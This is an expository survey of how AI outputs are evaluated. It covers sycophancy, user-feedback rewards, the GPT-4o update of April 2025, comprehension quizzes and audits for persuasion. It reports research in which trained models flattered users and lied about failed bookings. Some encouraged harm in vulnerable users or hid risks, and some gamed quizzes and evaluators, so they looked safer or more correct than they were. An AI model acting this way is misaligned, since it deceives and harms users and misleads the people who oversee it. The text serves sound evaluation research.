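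Information about the user had a larger effect without further training. The researchers gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user immediately before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of another person made little difference. The users were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real products. Still, a sycophancy test that leaves out the stored user profile may miss much of the behavior that users of a personalized assistant will see.

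### A label does not include the reason

Raters can prefer an answer for a good reason and still reinforce a trait they dislike. A preference label records only which answer won, so training also rewards any trait that usually accompanies quality. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model's own outputs can skew the preference data in a way that makes training amplify an unwanted behavior. The paper calls this alignment tampering, whether or not the model intends it.

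They first trained a model to respond to requests containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI, often irrelevantly, or a poor answer that did not. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. Yet in 41% of the preference pairs only the winner contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the loser did. People who labeled answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels learned the opposite of GPT-4.1's own preference, giving the higher score to the version with the keyword in 77% of otherwise similar pairs.

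Further training raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%, both with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm and with direct preference optimization, which trains on the labels without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. In other experiments, best-of-N selection amplified biases including promotion of Tesla, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation.

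A better reward model does not necessarily stop the keyword from spreading. Four independent reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when all else was equal, but still selected more answers with it because those answers were better. Two of the methods designed to make reward models more robust held the keyword's share to 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% for a method that let the keyword take over. Repeatedly collecting fresh labels eventually slowed both the spread of the keyword and the improvement in quality.

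The correlation in the main experiment was artificially strong. The researchers also tested what they call a weak correlation, which raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33% under best-of-16 selection. Pairs in which only the winner had the keyword still outnumbered pairs in which only the loser had it by 34 to 1, partly because each pair consisted of the best and worst of four answers. The keyword did not spread when it was unrelated to quality. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether strong enough correlations arise in ordinary training.

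Comparing matched pairs is useful for judging a preference dataset. If raters reject a trait when everything else is equal but the reward model gives it a higher score, the cause is a shortage of good answers without the trait in the outputs they rated, not the raters' judgment. Collecting more labels on the same outputs will not fix that.

### What changes when users supply the feedback

Users have an advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. Their feedback is also free and comes from real use of the product, whereas raters follow guidelines that may not reflect users' priorities.

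A user normally sees one answer rather than two to compare, and most users never react. Those who do react have often revealed their beliefs and feelings in the conversation, so the model can adapt its answer to the person who will score it. The model usually has no such information about a paid rater. Users also tend to rate advice before they find out how it turned out. Collecting feedback later could in principle correct this.

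*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which had been optimized for them. The model's average scores had a 0.95 correlation with how often users gave Love reactions to each version, an excellent result by the usual standards.

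Next they used it in training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the results in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. A small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7% and lowered the model's helpfulness scores by 4%. A larger weight increased hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

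The assistant also began to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one, where the assistant sometimes repeated its farewell at every turn. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase with the larger weight was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while the assistant produced about 2,000 extra farewells per 100,000 responses. The high correlation before training did not predict this because it was measured on models that had not yet been selected for whatever attracts hearts.

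Users can react favorably to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. Claude confirmed some users' stories of persecution and wrote complete romantic messages for others, who appeared to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it. Severe distortion of a user's view of reality was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had higher thumbs-up rates than average.

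This is a correlation, and the users who leave feedback may be unusual. In a long conversation, a user may also give a thumbs-up for something other than the risky part. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Even so, a developer could not rely on thumbs ratings to detect this kind of harm, and training on them might encourage it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

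OpenAI encountered the problem after an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, is the main account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

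A hypothetical calculation shows how a modest reweighting could do this. Suppose the primary reward favors a correction over an agreeing answer by 0.5, while the thumbs reward favors the agreeing answer by 1. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the total weight, the correction still leads by 0.05. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.10. The two rewards nearly cancel out at these weights, so a small change in weight reverses the direction of training. With β = 10 and even starting odds, the first mixture leads to 38% agreement and the second to 73%.

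Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they did not identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

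The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch decision "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

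The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on the same kind of user reaction as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a test that counts those clicks. The testers were useful because they applied a different standard. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs reward. It is good evidence that the review process failed, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

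### Why thumbs and continued chatting failed as rewards

*CharacterFlywheel*, a later report from Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model was meant to engage users, so user behavior should have been an unusually suitable measure of its success. The researchers trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. These two predictors ranked versions of the chatbot in much the same order as the main reward model, which relied on trained annotators. But the researchers concluded that neither was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

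- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely reward a clarifying question but may reward the full answer that follows it. The thumbs predictor therefore favored long answers over useful questions.
- **Endings.** Users often click thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when thanks and good wishes are common. The predictor gave credit to the pleasantries.
- **Different topics.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
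- **Earlier messages.** The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer.

These faults affect training differently. When an algorithm compares several answers to the same message, the topic and earlier conversation are the same for all of them, so a predictor that responds only to those features mostly fails to distinguish good answers from bad. The first two faults are more dangerous because they reward length and farewells, which the model can easily produce. Continued chatting is also ambiguous, since a user may write again because the answer was engaging or because it was wrong.

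The twelfth version was optimized too far. On conversations from real users, its answers scored higher on the reward model than the comparison version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Despite the higher predicted score, the share of users who engaged barely changed in the A/B test, and the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Afterward, Nie and colleagues used the thumbs and continuation predictors only to help rank candidate answers for training examples, and they capped how far that selection could go.

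The report gives no separate measurements for the four faults and calls the underlying study small. One of its experiments shows that unwanted style can come from sources other than the reward. The researchers removed all emojis from each answer before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot imitated the earlier messages in each conversation.

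Trained annotators are an imperfect alternative. For the type of reward model used in reinforcement learning, training appeared to improve accuracy by at most about one point when the researchers tested the models against one randomly selected annotator's choices. The improvement was about four points when they tested against choices that all three annotators agreed on. In this case, single labels were good enough to train on but too noisy to show whether the training had worked.

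### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had demonstrated more extreme versions of these failures in 2024, before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on approval from users played by other language models. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

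- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where users could not see it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks.
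- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

These behaviors emerged within a few rounds of training. In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while responding appropriately to everyone else. In a further test, this happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

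The earlier formula helps explain this. Optimization reweights the possible answers to each prompt separately, so the ideal result does not depend on a group's size. Size affects only how often the group appears in training. If a conversation reveals who is susceptible, the model can get everyone's approval by treating people differently. This is hard to see in averages, because if harmful answers went from never to always for 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

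The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's results on the safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations before training, which helped in several cases. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began to avoid bad ratings in a less obvious way, by discouraging users from traveling, for instance with remarks about the weather in New York.

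The experiments show what training can produce when users approve of harmful answers, but they can't show how often real users would approve. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. Simulated users also give a rating whenever the experiment needs one, whereas only one Meta AI message in a thousand received a heart. Conversations lasted one or two turns because training became unstable over longer ones.

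A language model playing a user may have weaknesses that people lack, and training can exploit those too. It may also fail to reproduce some human reactions, as with the simulated patients who never gave discharge summaries the worst ratings. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the work with people because of the cost of collecting new ratings after each round and because exposing vulnerable users to such a model would be ethically problematic. The share of real users who would reward this kind of harm is therefore unknown.

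## Comprehension checks

A comprehension check scores an output by what its readers can correctly answer or do after reading it. For example, after a chatbot explains a tenant's contract to her, a researcher could ask her whether the landlord may keep the deposit if she moves out two weeks before the notice period ends. Her answer is right or wrong regardless of whether she liked the explanation or thought it was clear.

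### Writing the questions and choosing the readers

The person writing the questions should base them on the source, here the contract, without seeing the output under test. Someone who has just read the chatbot's answer will tend to ask about what it mentions, so leaving out an exception would not lower the chatbot's score. The writer should also finish the answer key before any reader takes the quiz. A second person can then answer the questions from the contract alone. If an answer differs from the key, either the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong.

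Next, the researcher assigns readers at random. One group reads the chatbot's answer, another might read a competing answer or the contract itself, and a further group answers the questions without any text. This last group provides a baseline, since people get many questions right by guessing or from general knowledge. With five options per question, random guessing gives 20%, and implausible wrong options can raise the score well above that.

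The researcher has to decide whether readers may look back at the text. An open-book test suits advice that people will have in front of them when they use it, such as a chatbot's answer to a tenant who is writing to her landlord. A closed-book test also measures memory, which matters for advice that people act on later without rereading it.

People who already know the subject should not take part, because they can answer the questions without the text, so good and bad outputs get similar scores. Asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to screen them out. In the study of plain-language summaries by Guo and colleagues, self-described experts had the lowest quiz scores of any group and tended to spend less time on the task. Questions about education, or a short test beforehand, are probably more reliable.

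### How much the text taught

Raw accuracy mixes what readers learned with what they already knew. A simple formula separates the two:

gain = (accuracy with text − accuracy without text) / (1 − accuracy without text)

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. Suppose tenants who have read nothing answer 40% of the questions correctly, and tenants who have read the chatbot's answer get 70%. The gain is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, so readers learned half of what they would otherwise have missed. On an easier topic, a rise from 80% to 90% is also a gain of 0.50. If accuracy drops from 40% to 34%, the gain is −0.10, and the text has probably misled people.

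When two outputs share the same questions and no-text group, the gain ranks them in the same order as raw accuracy. The gain is more useful for comparing different topics or groups of readers. It becomes unstable when people already know nearly all the answers. If the no-text group scores 95%, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the gain by 0.20.

### Google's trial of simplified texts

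The largest experiment of this kind on AI-written text comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested a system that simplifies difficult passages while trying to keep all the information. They developed its instructions over 824 rounds of automatic revision, using one language model to judge readability and another to look for lost, added or distorted claims. They also used results from three smaller pilot studies with human readers to guide development, so the system may be somewhat tuned to this kind of quiz.

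The researchers chose 31 short texts from six subject areas and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each, with five options per question. They did this without seeing the simplified versions, and at least two researchers reviewed every question. They then recruited 4,563 people and screened out anyone with an education in the subject of the texts they would read. Each participant saw the original texts, the simplified texts or both, and took the quiz either open or closed book, which made six groups of about 760 people. Participants reported how confident they were after each answer and how easy the questions had been after each text.

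In the open-book groups, accuracy rose from 44.3% with the original texts to 48.2% with the simplified ones, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Closed-book accuracy was up to about 9 points lower for both kinds of text, but the difference between them was still about 4 points. Readers' confidence rose by 0.24 and perceived ease by 0.33, both on a five-point scale from −2 to 2.

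| Subject | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research papers | +14.6 points | Clear rise |
| Finance | +5.5 points | Clear rise |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 points | Upward trend only |
| Law | +3.5 points | Clear rise |
| Biology | Not among the listed gains | Clear rise |
| Literature and philosophy | Not among the listed gains | Clear rise |

If the six subjects count about equally toward the overall gain of 3.9 points, their changes must add up to about 23.4 points. The four listed gains already add up to 27.4, so accuracy in biology and literature must have fallen by about 2 points on average. A drop that small could easily be chance, since the interval for a single subject is about 6 points either way. But readers of those texts became more confident in their answers without any sign of answering better. Guidroz and colleagues conclude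 that higher confidence is not a good proxy for better comprehension.

A rise in confidence is also easier to detect than a gain in accuracy. With 100 people in each group instead of 760, the interval around the accuracy gain would have been about 6.5 points either way and included zero, while the rise in confidence would still have been clear. A small study could therefore show that readers feel more confident without showing whether they understand more.

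Some of the improvement in accuracy clearly came from readers learning from the simplified texts. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines fibrosis and emphysema. The original text described "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while the simplified version explained that emphysema damages the air sacs and that fibrosis is scarring. Accuracy generally improved most on the questions that readers of the original texts found hardest, though some of that pattern would appear by chance.

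No group answered without a text, so the trial can't show how much readers learned from either version. If people without a text had scored 20%, the rate for blind guessing, the gain would have been 0.30 for the original texts and 0.35 for the simplified ones, and the 3.9-point difference in scores would be an improvement of about a sixth. If they had scored 35%, the gains would have been 0.14 and 0.20, and the same difference would be an improvement of about two-fifths.

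In pilot studies with long texts, open-book participants searched for the answer instead of trying to understand the passage, so the researchers switched to short texts for the trial. They also dropped free-text answers because many were too brief to show what the person had understood. Participants on a paid survey site have a reason to finish quickly. Because of the pilots, the team also excluded people with prior expertise. The resulting quiz is easy to score but fairly shallow, and Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture the full depth of understanding. They also don't know how much a motivated reader would benefit.

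### When readers feel they understand but don't

In Google's trial, confidence and accuracy rose together overall, but in the study by Guo and colleagues, ratings did not reflect a real difference in comprehension. They took 50 scientific abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Crowdworkers rated the human and generated summaries about equally, but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. The questions were the same for every version. Llama 3 wrote them, so that GPT-4 would not write questions about its own text, and the researchers checked them by hand.

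The quiz covered only three points per abstract, and a second measure did not confirm the result. When participants wrote down everything they remembered, they recalled slightly more from some generated summaries than from the human ones, though the difference was not significant. Guo and colleagues scored recall by counting words shared with the summary, so participants could score higher by remembering its phrasing as well as its meaning. They could not identify which features of the human summaries helped.

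The ratings were consistently but weakly associated with quiz scores. Readers who rated a summary one standard deviation higher scored between 0.037 and 0.048 higher on the normalized quiz scale, depending on the quality rated. Chan and colleagues found no association among their 50 readers of health summaries, where no correlation between ratings and comprehension exceeded 0.08 in either direction. With so few readers, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of 0.3.

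In the same experiment, participants read three summaries by experts, then three that a model wrote for them after they had questioned a chatbot about the research. Yet their average total comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, and all nine average ratings rose too. Average ratings can thus be higher for the better version even when individual ratings are almost useless for identifying which readers understood it. The comparison is weakened because the expert summaries always came first and readers may have learned some of the answers from the chatbot itself. But the quiz contained only questions that the expert summary could answer, which should have put the personalized version at a disadvantage.

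The clearest case of feeling and learning moving in opposite directions comes from a classroom experiment. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 149 Harvard physics students to one of two teaching methods, then swapped the groups for the next class. In the lecture version, an instructor gave a polished explanation and solved the example problems. In the active version, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solutions. Both versions used the same handouts and slides. The test writer worked from a list of learning objectives and never saw the teaching materials, and the instructors never saw the tests.

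Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Students seem to have taken a smooth explanation as a sign of their own progress. A developer who chose between two tutoring chatbots by asking students how much they had learned might well pick the one that simply gave them the solutions.

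In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the reversal does not occur everywhere. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from the active session. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better judges of their own learning because they were further along in their education. This fits the Harvard data, where the feeling of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. Readers who know the least about a subject, and so most need a clear explanation, may also be the worst at judging whether they got one.

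Programmers also overestimate their understanding. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reuses data from an earlier experiment in which 50 students and 13 professional developers read short pieces of Java code. Readers claimed to understand the code in 304 of 440 cases (69.1%), but answered at least two of three questions correctly in only 215 (48.9%). In 29% of the cases where readers claimed to understand, they got fewer than two questions right. The counts include no cases where a reader denied understanding and then passed, perhaps because such readers did not have to answer the questions, so the data can reveal overconfidence but not underconfidence.

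Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed each of 49 people five explanations of heart-disease predictions and asked which facts about the patient the prediction system had used. Average understandability ratings varied little between explanations, from 0.66 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average error varied about fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.30. The explanation with the highest rating also had the highest error. It was one of the longer ones, which listed all the system's rules for high risk, and many participants preferred these even when they did not fully understand them.

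*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls an explanation plausible if people are likely to accept it, and comprehensible if they make few mistakes when applying it to new cases. In the paper's crowdsourced study of about 3,000 judgments, people did not generally find shorter rules more plausible, and in two of four subject areas they leaned towards longer ones. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 experiments on how different ways of writing code affect readers, and found that 83.3% tested whether readers got something right, while 16.7% relied entirely on readers' opinions.

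### How an output can still game the quiz

A model can improve its score by concentrating on whatever the quiz is likely to cover. The questions in these studies were quite predictable. Guo and colleagues asked one question each about a study's motivation, methods and main results. Chan and colleagues asked about motivation and results but not methods, which they considered less important for lay readers. A model trained on this second quiz could drop every sentence about methods without lowering its score.

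Limitations would probably disappear too, since neither set of questions was designed to cover them. Readers might not complain, because they often skip the limitations. August and colleagues also found that people who knew a topic well thought the simplest summaries were as engaging as the complex ones.

A quiz can also fail to detect that a text has persuaded its readers. In *Translating Legalese*, 120 people read summaries of US Supreme Court decisions, some by legal professionals and some by GPT-4, which was instructed, among other things, "to persuade a reader to agree with the logic and conclusion" of the court. The quiz had two questions. One was about the area of law, which participants identified correctly 96% of the time whichever version they read, so that question could hardly distinguish the summaries. The other was whether the court had ruled for or against something, such as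 abortion rights. About 80% of GPT-4's readers got it right, compared with 74% of all participants. The GPT-4 summaries did communicate the outcome better, but someone who had absorbed a one-sided account would have answered just as well as someone who understood both sides.

A quiz can also leave false statements untested. Suppose an output makes 20 claims, one of them false, and the quiz tests 2 chosen at random. It will leave the false claim untested 90% of the time. A quiz that tests 10 claims will still leave it untested half the time.

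Even when a question covers the false claim, the average score may not reveal how badly it misled readers. If all 20 claims have a question and the false one misleads every reader, accuracy drops by at most 5 points. If only 60% of readers would have answered that question correctly without the error, accuracy drops by 3 points, less than the 3.9 points that simpler wording added in Google's trial. An output that is wrong about something important could therefore still score higher than an accurate one because it is easier to read. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to questions where a mistake would have serious consequences and by examining the results for each question.

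Questions written from the source can't cover claims that the output has added, although that example assumes that every claim could appear in the quiz. Simplified texts often add explanations. If the chatbot tells the tenant that she has 60 days to appeal and the contract contains nothing about appeals, no question based on the contract will catch the mistake. *FactPICO* found many such additions in medical summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old models.

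Chan and colleagues found that personalization may make the problem worse. In separate tests of their summarizing methods, they compared explanations that GPT-5.2 had added with passages from the medical literature. The passages supported 64% of the added claims in ordinary summaries, but only 49–51% when the model had a profile of the reader. An unsupported claim may still be true, since each check used only five passages. But a quiz built from the source would not have covered these claims, so someone also has to check the output's statements for accuracy.

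Errors in the answer key reward outputs that make the same errors. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 60 days but the key says 30. An output that correctly says 60 loses a mark, and one that says 30 gains it. In a ten-question quiz, this gives the mistaken output an advantage of 10 percentage points. Random assignment and a larger sample won't help, because every reader who answers correctly loses the same mark.

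Comparing groups can expose some of these errors. People who have read the source should do better on each question than people who have read nothing. If they do clearly worse, the answer key may be wrong. If readers of the output do worse than readers of the source, the output may have distorted something. Guidroz and colleagues found several questions on which simplification appeared to lower accuracy, but they could not tell distortion from chance without more data.

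### Hidden questions, rotating questions and transfer tasks

Hiding the questions from whoever produces the text prevents the simplest form of teaching to the test. This was probably enough for the physics experiment, which ran in only two courses. It is less effective when a model trains on its quiz scores over many rounds. If the hidden questions stay the same, outputs that happen to include the tested facts score higher, so the model can gradually learn to include those facts without ever seeing a question.

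Rotating the questions makes this harder. For example, researchers could write a question for each of the 20 claims and give each reader two of them at random. A particular false claim then has a 90% chance of being left out of one reader's quiz, but only about a 10% chance of being left out of all the quizzes given to 22 readers. With 100 readers, about ten will answer the question on that claim, which is enough to notice if most of them get it wrong. The researchers could also write new questions for each round. These should vary in type as well as content, because a model can still learn to neglect limitations if none of the new questions are about them.

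New questions also make scores from different rounds hard to compare, since one set may be harder than another. The best solution is to test the model's old and new versions at the same time on the same fresh questions, with readers assigned to each version at random. This means paying new readers to read the old version's outputs in every round.

Writing good questions takes skilled work. Guidroz and colleagues recruited more participants instead of adding texts or questions, which would have taken more manual effort. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten questions per text, from which medical annotators picked four. On the texts that all the annotators reviewed, the questions they shared made up only 41% of the questions that any of them chose. Several selections may have been equally reasonable, but another panel of experts would evidently have produced a rather different test.

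A transfer task asks readers to apply what they have learned to a case that the text does not describe. The tenant might read about three other tenants, each with a different move-out date and notice period, and decide which of them would lose their deposits. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by how many mistakes people make on new cases drawn at random. To prepare readers for such a test, a model has to teach them the rule, which is what the tenant needs, because answers to particular cases won't be enough. Researchers can also generate many cases from one rule and calculate the correct answers, although misreading the rule would make the whole answer key unreliable.

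Sivaprasad and colleagues had people rate understandability by whether they knew how the system would behave for another patient, but tested them only on which facts had mattered for the current one. Showing people another patient and asking them to predict the system's behavior would have checked their ratings directly.

Transfer tasks are slower and depend partly on the reader's reasoning ability, so comparing outputs takes more people. Some texts, such as a summary of a court's ruling, contain no rule for readers to apply. A transfer task can also be too narrow. Oliveira and colleagues found that 37% of the experiments they reviewed required only one mental skill, often tracing what a program does step by step. Few asked people to relate similar pieces of code, and the tasks rarely resembled the work programmers normally read code to do, such as extending a program. A reader who can trace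 a program may still be unable to say what it is for, so doing well on one task doesn't guarantee general understanding.

All these methods need many readers. Even with about 760 people per group, Google's trial measured the overall gain only to within about 2.4 points. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many participants. Comprehension checks are therefore more practical for comparing versions of a model than for scoring every answer during training.

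Software can answer the quiz questions instead of people. A metric called QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a question-answering program can find the answers in a summary. When Guo and colleagues restricted their analysis to the most reliable responses, QAEval was the only one of ten automatic metrics that significantly predicted human quiz scores, though the relationship was as weak as it was for ratings. A question-answering program may also find the right answer in a sentence with too much jargon for the tenant to understand.

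## Testing whether a high score was won by persuasion

When approval rises after training, the outputs may have become better or only more convincing. To tell the difference, an auditor can show new readers outputs from before and after training, without saying which are which, and compare the readers' verdicts with gold labels.

### Running the audit

The auditor needs a random sample of questions, with one answer to each question from each version of the model. The answers need gold labels before any reader sees them. For the chatbot that advises tenants, two housing lawyers could read each contract without a time limit, label every answer right or wrong, and settle their disagreements.

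The readers should not have supplied any of the training labels. Each should judge equal numbers of answers from the two versions in random order, so that a lenient reader raises both approval rates by about the same amount. Nobody should see the same question twice, because someone who has already worked through a contract will judge the second answer more accurately. The readers should have the same time limit and tools that readers normally have when they give the score.

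For each version, the auditor then reports correctness, the approval rate, the false positive rate and the evaluation error, which is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label in either direction.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that readers accept, should count only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, because training changes which questions it gets wrong. Suppose the old version gets 60 questions wrong. Readers accept 20% of the 30 answers with easy-to-spot mistakes and 60% of the 30 with hard-to-spot mistakes, so the false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects all the easy-to-spot mistakes and leaves the other 30 answers unchanged, the rate rises to 60%, although no answer has become more convincing. On the 30 questions that both versions got wrong, the rate is 60% before and after training.

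Some evaluations report only correctness (p), approval (A) and evaluation error (E). Since E = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f, these three numbers and the approval identity are enough to work out how often readers accept wrong outputs (f) and correct ones (t):

f = (A + E − p) / (2(1 − p))

t = (A − E + p) / (2p)

If 50% of outputs are correct, readers approve 60% of outputs, and their evaluation error is 30%, then they approve 40% of wrong outputs (f) and 80% of correct ones (t). This f covers all wrong outputs, so a comparison between versions can still suffer from the problem above.

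### How many outputs to test

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. In other words, the test should detect a real rise of this size four times in five, and should report a difference only one time in twenty when there is none. The number of wrong outputs needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

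The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For a rise from 45% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0225, or about 170 wrong outputs per version. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% would take about 390. With 100 wrong outputs per version, the test would miss the 15-point rise more than 40% of the time.

These figures count only wrong outputs. If both versions are wrong on 35% of questions, finding 170 such questions takes a random sample of about 490. The auditor can reduce the readers' work by using the gold labels to choose what they see, but shouldn't show only wrong answers, because readers would soon learn to reject everything. A balanced mix of right and wrong answers avoids this, and the auditor can reweight the verdicts afterward. If the two versions differ in correctness on 30% of all questions but on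 only 20% of those in the sample, each verdict on such a question gets a weight of 1.5 in the overall rates.

The formula also assumes independent verdicts, which probably doesn't hold when a few readers each judge many outputs. Averages can hide that a model misleads a small minority of readers, as in the experiments with gullible simulated users, so the auditor should also report results by type of reader. Each group needs its own large enough sample.

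### A worked case in question answering and programming

Wen and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on two tasks, using about 150 hours of human readers' work. The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. The researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

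For question answering, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a training round, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. The question-answering readers had three minutes per item and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Readers rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval.

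A correct judgment in question answering earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In programming, a correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and an incorrect one $1, while "unsure" always earned $2. This scheme discourages answering "unsure", but it also rewards false certainty. A programmer with no idea whether the code works can expect $5 for claiming to be certain and $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. With one verdict per output, 250 problems and two versions, paying the programming readers for such an audit would have cost at most $4,500.

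The researchers trained their question-answering model, based on Llama-2-7B, against two reward models. One was task-specific and learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate. The other was general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them, so the researchers watched how their readers worked. Because the readers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests, the two that the most programs from the untrained model had passed. This proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one reader's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

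| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
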